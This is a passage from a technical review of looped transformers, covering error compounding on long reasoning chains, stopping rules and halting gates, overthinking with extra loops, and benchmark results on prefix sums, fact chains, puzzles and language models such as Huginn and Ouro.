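Both chain-following models eventually failed as the chains got longer. On 11, 19 and 29 relations, the register model gave the right final answer 100%, 70.3% and 1.6% of the time. The relay model scored 96.9%, 40.6% and 3.1%, even with the best loop count for each length chosen in hindsight. More loops didn't help, since its accuracy on 19 relations fell from 40.6% after 15 loops to 23.4% after 30.

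One cause is that the states needed for the next step deteriorate. The register model's marker can attend to the whole prompt, so a longer prompt can disturb it even during early steps. Liang, Jin and Pan compared 29-relation prompts with the same prompts cut off after 19 relations. Before each of steps 12 to 19, they replaced the marker's state in the long prompt with its state in the short one. Accuracy on that step rose from 5.5% to 83.6%, almost the same as in the short prompts. The signal that separates used from unused relations also weakened, to about a third of its normal strength by the 23rd relation.

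In the relay model, the intermediate values became less certain at later relations. The highest probability assigned to the correct person averaged 0.98 at the fifth relation and 0.71 at the 16th.

The other cause is that the models rarely recover from a mistake. Among 64 chains of 19 relations, the register model made an intermediate error in 21. It returned to the right path in two of those but didn't stay on it. Among 64 chains of 29 relations, it made an error in every one and never recovered for good. To recover, it would need the previous correct person, which the register has already overwritten. The relay model keeps earlier values at their own positions, but they may be too old to use.

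Without recovery, small error rates compound. Let h_k be the chance of an error at step k when all earlier steps were right. The chance of completing K steps without an error is the survival product

S_K = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_K)

If the error rate h is the same at every step, the probability of completing a K-step chain without error is (1 − h)^K. A model with a 1% error rate per step therefore completes only about 37% of 100-step chains (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). To complete 90% of them, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

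A constant error rate is too optimistic for the register model, as this calculation from its results shows:

| Relations | Accuracy | Accuracy expected if h = 1% | Constant h that would give the observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 19 | 70.3% | 83% | 1.8% |
| 29 | 1.6% | 75% | 13% |

The last column assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong. The implied error rate rises steeply with length, as one would expect if the states themselves are deteriorating. Good accuracy a few steps beyond training is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy many steps beyond it.

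On parity, the final answer can be right despite some of these errors, because a second wrong flip cancels the first. If each of K steps independently flips the result by mistake with probability h, the final answer is right with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2h)^K). For h = 0.01 and K = 100, 57% of runs give the right answer, but only 37% contain no error.

### Does a right answer show step-by-step computation?

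A model can also reach the right answer without tracking every intermediate value, if the task doesn't require it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) explains this with a task that repeatedly multiplies a running value by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus.

Suppose the modulus is 50, the running value is s, and the next two inputs are 10 and 5. The first step gives 10s + 1. The second gives 5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6, which has remainder 6 for every s, so a model can ignore everything before these two inputs. A single step can erase less than this, but 29 of the 49 nonzero multipliers map some different values of s to the same result. With a prime modulus such as 11, no nonzero multiplier does this, so the final answer can depend on the whole input sequence.

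Liang and Pan studied a model that reasons through a short series of hidden vectors instead of a loop. With modulus 50, the model formed the intermediate values on problems of two or three steps, but on longer problems only the last one or two values were readable. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and even those values were no longer readable.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* found a similar pattern in looped models. With modulus 50, the register model solved longer problems than it had trained on, but its intermediate values were hard to read until near the end. With modulus 11, the one prime on which it generalized, almost the whole sequence was readable. The same was true when it followed relations between people in a graph, where each relation was a permutation of the people and so erased no information. The relay model also gave right answers on some tasks with steps that lose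 information, even though many of its intermediate values were unreadable.

A prime modulus removes this shortcut but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the full procedure, as the failures on other primes show. In one of Sesodia and colleagues' successful runs, linear probes never found links 2 to 7 of an eight-link walk, but this doesn't prove that the model skipped those steps, because it could have stored the links in a form that the probes couldn't read. Patching gives more convincing evidence because it tests whether changing an intermediate value changes the later ones in the predicted way.

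The distinction also applies to the standard binary tasks. In parity, the result at every step depends on all the earlier bits. In binary addition, half of all random columns produce a carry that doesn't depend on the lower columns, because two 0s never produce a carry and two 1s always do. A model that looked back only ten columns for carries would therefore get at least 96% of random 40-digit sums completely right.

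## Deciding when to stop looping

A looped transformer can produce an answer after any loop, but the update h_{t+1} = F(h_t) does not indicate which answer is final. A stopping rule can use knowledge of the task, the model's own outputs, or a learned signal. Stopping too late wastes computation and can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Using a known loop count

The simplest rule is to run T(n) loops on an input of length n. Fan and colleagues used this rule for their main results, with T(n) = n. The rule needs no threshold, but it works only if the input length determines the number of steps.

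It also assumes that the trained model keeps the same pace at every length, but the parity models of Wu and colleagues did not. Detecting this drift requires some longer inputs with known answers.

### Choosing the most confident output

Fan and colleagues also tested a rule that doesn't need T(n). It runs the model for some maximum number of loops, T_max, and then picks the loop

T = the t from 1 to T_max that minimizes CE(p_t, ŷ_t)

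Here p_t denotes the model's output probabilities after loop t, ŷ_t is the answer formed by taking the highest-scoring tokens at that loop, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The rule treats the model's own answer as if it were correct, so it picks the loop where the model is most confident.

Suppose a model gives its two answer tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 after loop 3, and 0.98 and 0.99 after loop 4. The average loss is 0.43 at loop 3 and 0.015 at loop 4, so loop 4 is the better stopping point under the rule.

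The model has to run all T_max loops before the rule can be applied. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping as soon as the loss falls below a threshold instead, which saves the remaining loops, but someone has to set the threshold.

### Answers that stay and answers that drift

The confidence rule worked better on some of the six tasks than on others. On addition, copying, multiplication and unique set, the models kept the right answer for several loops after finding it, although training never required this. On parity and binary sum, the answer soon changed.

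The hand-written programs behave the other way round when they run for extra loops, and Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The parity step is an XOR, so any 1 that reaches the answer slot flips the answer, which could cause errors in a trained model that loops too long. For 1101, the result after four loops is 1, but a stray 1 in loop 5 would change it to 0. Binary sum has the same weakness, because every extra 1 raises the total. The program feeds in exact zeros once the bits run out, but a trained model has to learn to do this, and the loss on an n-bit input doesn't depend on anything after loop n.

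Input injection might make the problem worse by adding the original bits to the state in every loop. It can't be the whole cause, because Wu and colleagues' models received the input only once and were still sensitive to timing. Parity also doesn't always drift. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to output the running parity at every position, accuracy on 32-bit strings stayed almost constant between 24 and 48 loops.

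### One input or a whole batch

Fan and colleagues used the confidence rule either to pick a loop for each input separately, or to pick one loop for the whole batch by averaging the loss over all test inputs of the same length. Both methods worked about equally well on the four tasks where the answer stays the same with further looping. On parity and binary sum, choosing per input was worse than choosing per batch.

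One likely reason is noise. Suppose a parity model is usually most confident at the right loop, but each wrong loop has a 5% chance of having higher confidence on a given input. With 30 wrong loops, the right loop has the highest confidence only 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% of the time. A wrong loop still gives the right bit about half the time, so accuracy would be around 60%. Averaging over thousands of inputs removes most of this noise. The noise matters less on a task like copying because several neighbouring loops give the same right answer.

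The batch rule works because all inputs of one length need the same number of loops. In effect, it estimates T(n) from unlabelled inputs. It would not suit sudoku, where puzzles of the same size can need different amounts of work.

### Waiting for the output to settle

Another approach is to stop when the output stops changing. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The rule stops at the first loop t ≥ 2 where

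KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) ≤ ε

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) reports that the language model Huginn uses this rule for each token it generates, with ε = 0.0005. Other versions measure the change in the scores before they become probabilities, or in the hidden state.

These rules can't stop before the second loop, because they compare two outputs. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested them against a confidence rule on MANO, a task made up of arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to 10 operations. The model could run up to six loops.

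| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average loops | Speed relative to six loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six loops | 100.0% | 6.00 | 1.00× |
| Probability of the top answer | 100.0% | 1.26 | 1.36× |
| KL divergence | 99.9% | 2.32 | 1.11× |
| Change in the hidden state | 99.5% | 5.80 | 0.90× |

The hidden state kept changing long after the answer was right, so the last rule saved almost no loops and its overhead made the model slower. The best rule cut the loops by nearly 80% but made the model only 1.36 times as fast, because the loops account for only part of the running time in such a small model.

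A stable output can also be wrong. If the computation moves along the sequence from loop to loop, the output at the last position may stay the same for many loops before the computation reaches it. A rule that checks only that position could stop far too early. On a task where the output never stabilizes, the rule may never trigger.

### Overthinking

Overthinking means losing a correct answer by running too many loops. Zhang and colleagues measured it by running the same models for different numbers of loops on lists of 32 items. The table shows the percentage of positions the models got right, averaged over three runs.

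| Loops | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, small models | 38 | 69 | 95 | 97 | 91 | 85 | 78 |
| S4, large models | 38 | 79 | 96 | 86 | 74 | 69 | 64 |
| Addition modulo 60 | 53 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 45 | 12 | 5 |

All three groups trained with about eight loops at this length. The S4 models needed more to finish, so extra loops first raised their accuracy and then lowered it. The larger models peaked sooner and lost more accuracy afterwards, so size alone doesn't prevent overthinking.

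Accuracy can drop abruptly when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. Zhou and colleagues trained models to simulate small machines, using a fixed 32 loops and scoring only the final answer. These models were 100% accurate after 32 loops but 61% accurate after 33.

Training with a varying number of loops can help a model keep its answer as looping continues. Zhou and colleagues trained some models with exactly four extra loops and others with a random number from zero to eight, averaging four. After 36 loops, the fixed-count models were more accurate, at 94.0% versus 87.3%, but by loop 64 their accuracy was 30.0%, compared with 85.6% for the random-count models. Kohli and colleagues also found that models trained with varying loop counts lost confidence in their answers more slowly as the loops continued.

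Bansal and colleagues proposed a training method to counter overthinking that varies the loop count but blocks gradients from reaching the earlier loops. When Zhou and colleagues adapted it, only one of three models learned the task. With the same random loop counts but gradients flowing through every loop, all three learned it and kept 97.9% accuracy at loop 64. In this setting, the benefit came from varying the loop count, and blocking gradients made learning harder.

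Changing how the state carries over between loops can help too. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) tested a looped model called TRM on hard sudoku puzzles. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 executed layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. A model that also kept a learned running summary of its earlier outputs continued to improve over that range, reaching 90.9%.

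Overthinking is a particular problem for rules that stop looping based on confidence if the model remains confident as it gets worse. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) ran the language model Ouro for six loops instead of the four used in training. The extra loops lowered accuracy, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was wider after the last loop (0.18 to 0.21) than after the first (0.13 to 0.14). Huginn, which was trained with random loop counts, did not get worse with more loops.

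### Calculating the stopping point from frontier speed

If a model solves v positions per loop, it should finish a sequence of length n after about n/v loops. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule:

T* = ⌈n/v⌉

Zhang and colleagues measure v on inputs of the training lengths, where the answers are known. For n = 48 and v = 2, the rule gives 24 loops. The schedule used to train these S4 models, ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3, would give only nine, enough for the frontier to reach about position 18. They report that their rule scored far higher than the training schedule at this length and came close to the best result at any loop count.

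For n = 32 the rule gives 16 loops, where the small S4 models' accuracy peaked. The rule worked less well for n = 64, where it gives 32 loops. Accuracy was 60% after 32 loops, compared with 66% after 24. No loop count solved most of these longer lists completely, because the frontier breaks up on long inputs and early answers may be lost before the later ones are ready.

The rule suits tasks with an answer at every position, because v is then easy to measure. For tasks with a single final answer, one could record the first loop that gives the correct answer at several lengths and fit a line, but the line would have to stay accurate beyond those lengths.

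### Learned halting signals

A model can also learn a stopping signal from its hidden state. Adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced for recurrent networks in 2016, does this by adding up a score from each loop. The Universal Transformer applied it separately at every position. *LT2* (2026) gives a version for looped transformers. After loop t, a small network computes

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

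where w and b are learned and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The position stops at the first loop where p_1 + p_2 + … + p_t ≥ 1 − ε, with ε = 0.01. If the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the running total is 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1, so the position stops after loop 4. In Graves's method, training also penalizes extra computation, since otherwise the model would have no reason to stop early.

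Newer gates, following a 2021 method called PonderNet, treat each score as the probability of stopping now, given that the model has not stopped already. If e_t is that probability, the overall chance of stopping at loop t is

q_t = e_t × (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_{t−1})

With the same four scores, the probability of having stopped by loop 4 is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.74. A rule that stops when this probability reaches 0.99 would continue. The last permitted loop gets the remaining probability.

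Stopping each position separately also risks errors from freezing its state too early. The Universal Transformer copies a halted position's state unchanged into all later loops, and Zhou and colleagues found that similar early freezing caused errors in their models. They found the same problem in a maze-solving network that Bansal and colleagues had trained to avoid overthinking. When they froze each pixel's state as soon as its answer reached its final value, the network solved none of 32 mazes. It solved all 32 when they froze the states four loops later, or when they saved the early answers separately and let the states keep updating.

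### Is the gate at fault, or the model?

A learned gate often affects training as well as stopping. In the usual method, the loss is

loss = q_1ℓ_1 + q_2ℓ_2 + … + q_Tℓ_T + β × KL(q ‖ π)

Here ℓ_t is the loss on the answer after loop t. The last term, with strength β, pushes the gate toward a preset distribution π. A loop that the gate rarely chooses has little influence on training. So if the model performs badly, the gate may be choosing the wrong loops, or it may have caused the model to learn poor intermediate states.

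Popescu and colleagues separated the two explanations by training some models with fixed weights π_t in place of q_t. These models had no gate, so after training they stopped looping when the logit margin, the gap between the top two scores, was large enough. The table shows the average number of loops needed to reach a given accuracy on MANO, over three seeds.

| Loss weights | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
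|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, more on early loops | Logit margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Learned, same preset | Linear gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Learned, same preset | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Fixed, equal | Logit margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | Not reached |
| Learned, equal preset | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | Not reached |
| Learned, equal preset | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | Not reached | Not reached |

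They then froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. On models trained with fixed weights, the new gates stopped early with little loss of accuracy, so a gate can learn a good stopping rule. On models trained jointly with a gate, the new gates did no better than the originals, so the problem was mostly in the states that joint training produced. One jointly trained model got only 76.1% right even after all six loops.

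The difference was smaller on parity with 1 to 40 bits. Equal fixed weights reached 99.6% using 1.30 loops on average, and a linear gate reached the same score using 1.77. The training and test lengths were the same, so these results don't show how either method stops on longer strings.

### Learning which loops to train

Kuo and colleagues' method, RL-Halting, also learns a distribution over stopping loops, but trains it differently. At each loop, it averages the hidden state over all positions and passes the result through one linear layer to get the stopping probability. For each training example, it draws one loop from the resulting distribution and applies the loss only there. It makes that loop more likely if the loss was lower than usual and less likely if it was higher. Gradients from this update do not reach the transformer, so the stopping layer affects the model only by determining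 which loops are trained.

At test time, on inputs up to length 60, the model used its most probable loop among the first 30. On addition, this loop came later as the numbers got longer, although the model had not been given T(n).

The method depends on a small training bonus for spreading probability over several loops. Without the bonus, the model almost always stopped at one early loop, and accuracy on longer additions, measured at the best loop, fell from 45.0% to 12.5%. With a bonus 100 times larger, accuracy was 31.4%. A PonderNet-style gate reached 29.4% and varied much more between runs.

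### Oracle accuracy and policy accuracy

Kuo and colleagues scored each model in two ways:

- **Oracle accuracy** counts an input as solved if the answer is right after at least one loop. They checked loops 1 to n + 2.
- **Policy accuracy** counts it as solved only if the answer is right at the loop that the stopping rule chooses.

The oracle needs the correct answer to pick the loop, so nobody could use it in practice. It shows whether the model ever reached the answer. The table gives oracle accuracy in percent on lengths 20 to 60, with the drop to policy accuracy in brackets.

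| Loops during training | Addition | Copying | Unique set | Balanced brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 (−16.4) | 62.3 (−29.3) | 66.1 (−41.7) | 84.6 (−32.8) |
| n | 22.1 (−7.8) | 68.7 (−24.9) | 78.5 (−14.0) | 66.6 (−32.4) |
| Random, within 5 of n | 30.9 (−1.3) | 55.9 (−1.5) | 73.2 (−4.4) | 88.2 (−2.8) |
| Learned by the model | 45.0 (−5.8) | 43.2 (−1.9) | 82.8 (−5.3) | 97.5 (−4.3) |

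A large gap means that the model often reaches the right answer at one loop but the stopping rule picks another. This was the main problem for unique-set models that always trained with 20 loops. They got 75.6% of inputs wrong, and choosing the best loop would have lowered that error rate by 41.7 percentage points.

A low oracle score means better stopping can't help much. The addition models trained with n loops got 85.7% of longer sums wrong, and 77.9% had no right answer at any loop checked. The gap between the actual and oracle scores can therefore be small even when results are poor, as it was for the learned schedule on copying.

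Models trained at random loop counts had the smallest gap on all four tasks, even though they simply stopped after n loops. Making the answer last for several loops can therefore help more than using an elaborate stopping rule.

The gap is an inexact measure of stopping errors, because the oracle and policy scores come from partly different sets of runs, and at lengths 20 and 25 the learned rule could stop at a loop that the oracle didn't check. Oracle accuracy is also almost meaningless for parity, because a model that outputs 0 after one loop and 1 after another is always right at some point. A fairer test would score all inputs after the same loop and repeat this for each loop.

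### The threshold can decide the winner

Most of these rules need a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change how they compare. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's built-in gate with simple confidence and convergence rules on two model sizes and six benchmarks. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the 12 cases and used fewer loops in seven, but it did both in only three.

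Pagadala then compared the gate with a small classifier trained to predict whether Ouro's answer would change in later loops. Each could lose at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all four loops. When the threshold only had to meet this limit on the development data, the gate saved more loops, by 2.2% of the four-loop total. When the threshold also had to allow for sampling error, the classifier saved more, by 5.3%. The classifier had no clear advantage over the simple KL rule, and on one new benchmark it lost 3.3 points of accuracy. A threshold chosen on short problems could also lose too much accuracy on longer ones.

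Choosing an earlier loop's answer also saves no computation if the later loops still run, as Le and colleagues point out. Ouro's released code, for example, runs all four loops before the gate picks an answer.

### Diagnosing a stopping problem

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| High oracle accuracy, much lower policy accuracy | The rule picks the wrong loop | Plot accuracy after every loop and mark the loops that the rule chooses |
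| Low oracle accuracy, small gap | The model never reaches the answer | Check short inputs and intermediate results before changing the stopping rule |
| Early positions right, late ones wrong | The frontier has not reached the end | Measure v and run ⌈n/v⌉ loops |
| Accuracy rises and then falls on inputs of one length | Overthinking | Check whether the same inputs were right at an earlier loop |
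| The best loop moves away from T(n) on longer inputs | The model's pace differs slightly from its training schedule | Plot the best loop against length, using longer inputs with known answers |
| Choosing one loop per batch works, but choosing per input fails | The answer does not stay put, and confidence is noisy | Count how often the output changes after the right loop |
| The output is steady but wrong | The rule stopped before the work was done, or the model settled on a wrong answer | Run more loops and see whether the answer changes |
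| Confidence stays high while accuracy falls | The model is overconfident in later loops | Compare average confidence with accuracy after each loop |
| A learned gate does worse than a fixed loop count | The gate chooses badly, or joint training produced poor states | Freeze the model, fit a new gate, and compare it with a confidence rule |
| Halting positions separately causes errors further along | Other positions still need updates from the halted ones | Save the answers but let the states update, or halt a few loops later |

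## Which tasks benefit, from prefix sums to language models

A looped transformer can beat an ordinary one for two reasons. Sharing weights can lead training to a better solution, and extra loops at test time can let the trained model finish problems that need more steps. Researchers test weight sharing by comparing a looped model with an unlooped one that executes the same number of layers, and they test extra loops by running one trained model for different numbers of loops. Many studies make only one of these comparisons, so when looping helps on a task, the reason is often unclear.

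### Prefix sums

After training on 32-bit prefix sums, Bansal and colleagues' convolutional networks solved nearly all 512-bit strings, and so did Labovich's best looped transformers. Zhang and colleagues trained four looped transformers in a set-up that differed from Labovich's in several ways. Two of the four reached 128 bits, and none reached 256.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Labovich |
|---|---|---|
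| Layers in the block | 2 | 1 |
| Numbers per vector | 128 | 256 |
| Reach of attention | Any distance | A window of five positions |
| Training strings | 10,000, cut to random lengths from 4 to 32 bits | 8,000, all 32 bits long |
| Loops in training | One per bit | Random, up to 30 |
| Loops at 512 bits | 512 | 500 |
| Runs | 4 | 10 per setting |
| 512-bit strings solved | 0% | Up to 99.9% |

Both gave the model plenty of loops at 512 bits, so the loop count can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is the attention window, which Labovich introduced because rotary position codes, a common way of marking relative distance, made the models fail on longer strings. The window keeps the number of neighbours a position can attend to the same in a 512-bit string as in a 32-bit one. Under global attention, a position near the end of a 512-bit string can attend to about 16 times as many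 others as in training, and small amounts of attention to the wrong ones can add up.

Convolutions are local in the same way. Labovich's transformers therefore fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why convolutional networks succeed, although they seem at first to contradict it.

Locality isn't enough by itself, because Labovich's windowed models solved no 512-bit strings without input injection. The learning rate may also contribute to the gap, since Labovich's best design averaged only 84.4% at 0.0003, the rate Zhang and colleagues used for models of this size. Four runs at one rate could easily miss a better setting. Changing only the attention window in Zhang and colleagues' model, to five positions, would show how much of the gap comes from locality.

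This result requires extra loops. Information can cross at most four positions per loop in Labovich's one-layer model, so an answer that depends on all 512 bits takes at least 128 loops. The models never ran for more than 30 loops in training. Zhang and colleagues also tried a schedule in which the number of loops grows only with the logarithm of the length. At 512 bits it allows 12 loops, so information would have to cross about 43 positions per loop. Models using this schedule failed at every tested length beyond 32.

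It is harder to say whether weight sharing also helps. An ordinary 15-layer model with the same window can't access bits far enough back to solve 512-bit strings, so Labovich left it out of the comparison on long strings.

### Chains of facts

To name the spouse of a song's performer, a model has to look up the performer and then that person's spouse. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli and colleagues studied this problem with facts stored in the model's weights, so the prompt contained only a starting point and a list of relations. They tested weight sharing and extra loops separately.

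The weight-sharing test used 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts about them. The training data included every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-step questions that left out 5% of the facts. The test questions combined only those omitted facts, so each one required a model to chain two facts it had been trained on only in isolation.

| Block × loops | Layers executed | Two-step questions on the held-out facts |
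|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 (ordinary) | 4 | Fails |
| 8 × 1 (ordinary) | 8 | Fails |
| 4 × 2 | 8 | Learns in about 7,000 passes through the data |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | Learns in about 2,000 passes |

The ordinary eight-layer model and the four-layer block looped twice both execute eight layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference. Kohli and colleagues suggest that it comes from where the facts are stored. In an ordinary transformer, early layers look up the first fact and later layers look up the second, so training doesn't lead the later layers to store a fact that never appears as the second step. In a looped model, the same layers perform both lookups, so a fact stored once is available at either step.

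Their measurements of the hidden state fit this explanation. The ordinary model often had the right intermediate answer, such as the performer, but couldn't take the next step from it. The looped model first memorized the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about facts it had already combined, and much later learned to combine the held-out facts. If training had stopped before this last stage, looping would have looked useless for this purpose.

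This benefit required no extra loops at test time, but extra loops became useful when the chains were longer than any in training. In one version that Le and colleagues describe, the model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 steps, then solved some longer chains when it ran for more loops. The model evidently doesn't need a separate loop for each step, since its longest training chains had more steps than it had loops.

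Models trained with random loop counts did best on long chains, but overthinking still limited how far extra loops could take them.

### Sudoku, mazes and chess

Two small looped models from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), are well known for solving puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a fast block that runs several times for each update of a slower one. Gao and colleagues cite both models as evidence that looping suits sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that require inferring an abstract rule from examples.

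According to Labovich, the papers that introduced the two models tested them only on puzzles like those in training and with the same number of loops. Their results therefore support looping as a way to train a puzzle solver, but not the claim that more loops solve harder puzzles. Both models also use deep supervision, which applies the loss at several points during a run, so weight sharing may not be the only reason they perform well.

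Labovich tested models on harder puzzles than they were trained on. The sudoku puzzles came from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's dataset, which rates difficulty by how often a conventional solver has to undo a guess. The models trained on 40,000 puzzles from the easier 80%, which required fewer than 38 undone guesses, and the hard test used puzzles above that level. In chess, the models had to find the best move. They trained on puzzles rated below 1600, and the hard test used puzzles rated from 1600 to 2000. The table gives the best average accuracy for each kind of model.

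| Model | Sudoku, training difficulty | Sudoku, harder | Chess, training difficulty | Chess, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, one layer | 57.8% | 34.7% | 78.3% | 41.3% |
| Ordinary, 15 layers | 3.9% | 0.2% | 78.0% | 40.5% |

On sudoku, the looped model was far better than the ordinary model even at the training difficulty, so its advantage isn't limited to harder puzzles. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing, because the looped model also executed more layers. It ran for up to 30 loops in training, twice as many layers as the ordinary model, and 500 loops at test time, more than 30 times as many. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of extra loops, because the hard-puzzle scores all come from 500 loops.

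Tests of TRM with different numbers of loops give better evidence. As loops were added, the original model's performance peaked and then declined, but the version with a running summary of its earlier outputs kept improving. Extra loops can therefore help a great deal on sudoku, but only if the design keeps the state usable throughout.

On chess, looping reduced the parameter count but barely improved accuracy. Labovich describes chess as the least naturally iterative of the three tasks. In sudoku, filling in one cell often determines another, so repeated passes over the board can make progress. The chess models had to output only one move and may have relied more on recognizing familiar patterns.

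In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) suggest that looping changes what a model can learn after it has mastered the easy examples. They trained two toy models to predict the last symbol in short random sequences. One applied a single attention layer once, and the other applied it three times. Both quickly learned the most predictable sequences. The non-looped model then stopped improving on the least predictable ones, while the looped model's accuracy on them rose from 44.7% to 54.7%. The looped model also did three times as much computation, so a model with three distinct layers would have been a fairer comparison.

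### Reasoning against memorizing

In language models, looping seems to help some abilities and harm others. Saunshi and colleagues compared a 12-layer block run twice with an ordinary 24-layer model. The looped model scored five points higher on math word problems, but its perplexity was worse, at 7.90 against 7.40. A perplexity of 7.40 means that the average uncertainty in predicting a token equals that of choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

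Perplexity averages over all tokens in ordinary text. Many of them depend on knowing a name, a date or a common phrase, and few require several steps of reasoning. A model can therefore get better at math word problems while getting slightly worse at predicting text overall.

Saunshi and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off between reasoning and memorizing. Stored facts take up parameters, and the looped model has half as many distinct layers to hold them. Reasoning depends more on the number of steps, which looping preserves. The models' weaker recall of facts and stronger results on simple reasoning tasks support this view. So does the finding that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, with a larger relative benefit on tasks that need more reasoning. Under this trend, each further gain of the same size requires doubling the number of loops.

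The five-point gain on math came from one way of dividing the 24 layers, and other divisions gave little gain or a loss. The task groups also differ in more than their need for reasoning, since math problems also require knowledge of words and arithmetic. So the experiment shows that an improvement in some abilities may not show up in perplexity, but it doesn't show that looping improves reasoning in general.

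Other comparisons reviewed by Le and colleagues had mixed results. In the *Mixture-of-Recursions* experiments, a model with two fixed loops had a higher loss than an ordinary model with the same estimated computation (2.808 against 2.782), but its average benchmark accuracy was 0.3 points higher. This resembles the result of Saunshi and colleagues on a much smaller scale. In another study, replacing distinct layers with four loops of shared ones increased the loss, but RINS, which repeats an early block of layers, reduced it at large computing budgets. Le and colleagues conclude that adding loops to a model of fixed size and replacing its layers with loops are different interventions, and that a benefit from one doesn't imply a benefit from the other.

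### Extra loops in Huginn and Ouro

Huginn is a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with a random number of loops that averaged 32. Le and colleagues report the following results for a single trained model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The speeds come from a separate text-generation test.

| Loops | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag accuracy | 58.5% | 64.7% | 65.2% |
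| Tokens generated per second | 726 | 380 | 201 |

Going from 8 to 16 loops raised Huginn's accuracy by about six points, but going from 16 to 32 added only half a point and nearly halved the speed. These loop counts are all within the range used to train Huginn. The result shows that Huginn can run with fewer loops with some loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that Huginn can reason further by running for more loops than it did in training.

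A harder test increases the number of steps needed. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave models short programs such as `K = apple`, `B = K`, `D = B` and asked for the value of D. Each program mixed two or more chains of assignments, so the model had to follow the right one. They measured reach, the longest chain a model could follow with at least 80% accuracy.

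Looping made little difference to the pretrained models. On programs with three chains, the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro had a reach of 0, 1.6, 2.3 and 2.2 lines after one, two, three and four loops, and a fifth loop added nothing. Huginn's reach stayed between 1.4 and 1.6 lines at 8, 16 and 32 loops. Thirteen ordinary language models did about as well, with reaches from 1.4 to 3.6 lines. A repeatable block was therefore not enough to make these models repeat a useful step.

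Jin and colleagues then added a small adapter to Ouro. It modifies the hidden state h at the input of one layer in each loop:

h → s·h + B·A·h

Here s is a single learned number, and the thin matrices A and B limit the rest of the change to eight directions. The adapter has 32,769 parameters, and Ouro's weights stay frozen. The adapter processes each position separately, so it can't itself move information along the program. Jin and colleagues trained it with four loops on chains of up to 40 lines, penalizing changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

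| Loops | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach with the adapter, in lines | 7.4 | 25 | 60 | About 146 | At least 160 |

These scores are for programs with two chains, where the frozen model never got beyond 2.5 lines. With eight loops, Ouro followed 160-line chains with 87% accuracy, although guessing between the two chains would score 50%. With 12 loops, accuracy was lower than with eight at every tested length, including 91% on four-line chains and 68% on 64-line chains.

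With a similar adapter, Huginn's reach rose from 31 lines after eight loops to 58 after 16, then fell to 30 after 32 and 13 after 64. Both models peaked at about twice the number of loops used to train the adapter. Huginn's original training averaged 32 loops, well above its peak, which suggests that the adapter's training had more influence on where it peaked than the original training did.

The adapter mostly brings out an ability the frozen layers already have. When Jin and colleagues applied it only in the first loop, the later, unmodified loops continued the computation, and Ouro's reach still rose from 9.5 lines after two loops to 21.5 after three and about 25 after four. Each line of the program passes on which chain it belongs to, and attention reaches further back with later loops.

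The number of loops used in training also affected how many lines the adapter followed per loop, much as it set the frontier speed in Zhang and colleagues' small models. Adapters trained with one, two and four loops followed 12.5, 4.4 and 1.9 lines in the first loop. But a second loop reduced the reach of the adapter trained with one loop to about two lines, which suggests that a model that learns to finish in one pass may be unable to use another.

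An adapter of the same kind let Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, follow chains of up to 50 lines in a single pass, without looping. Repeating nine of its middle layers once raised accuracy on 64-line chains from 34% to 66%, and repeating them twice raised it to 92%.

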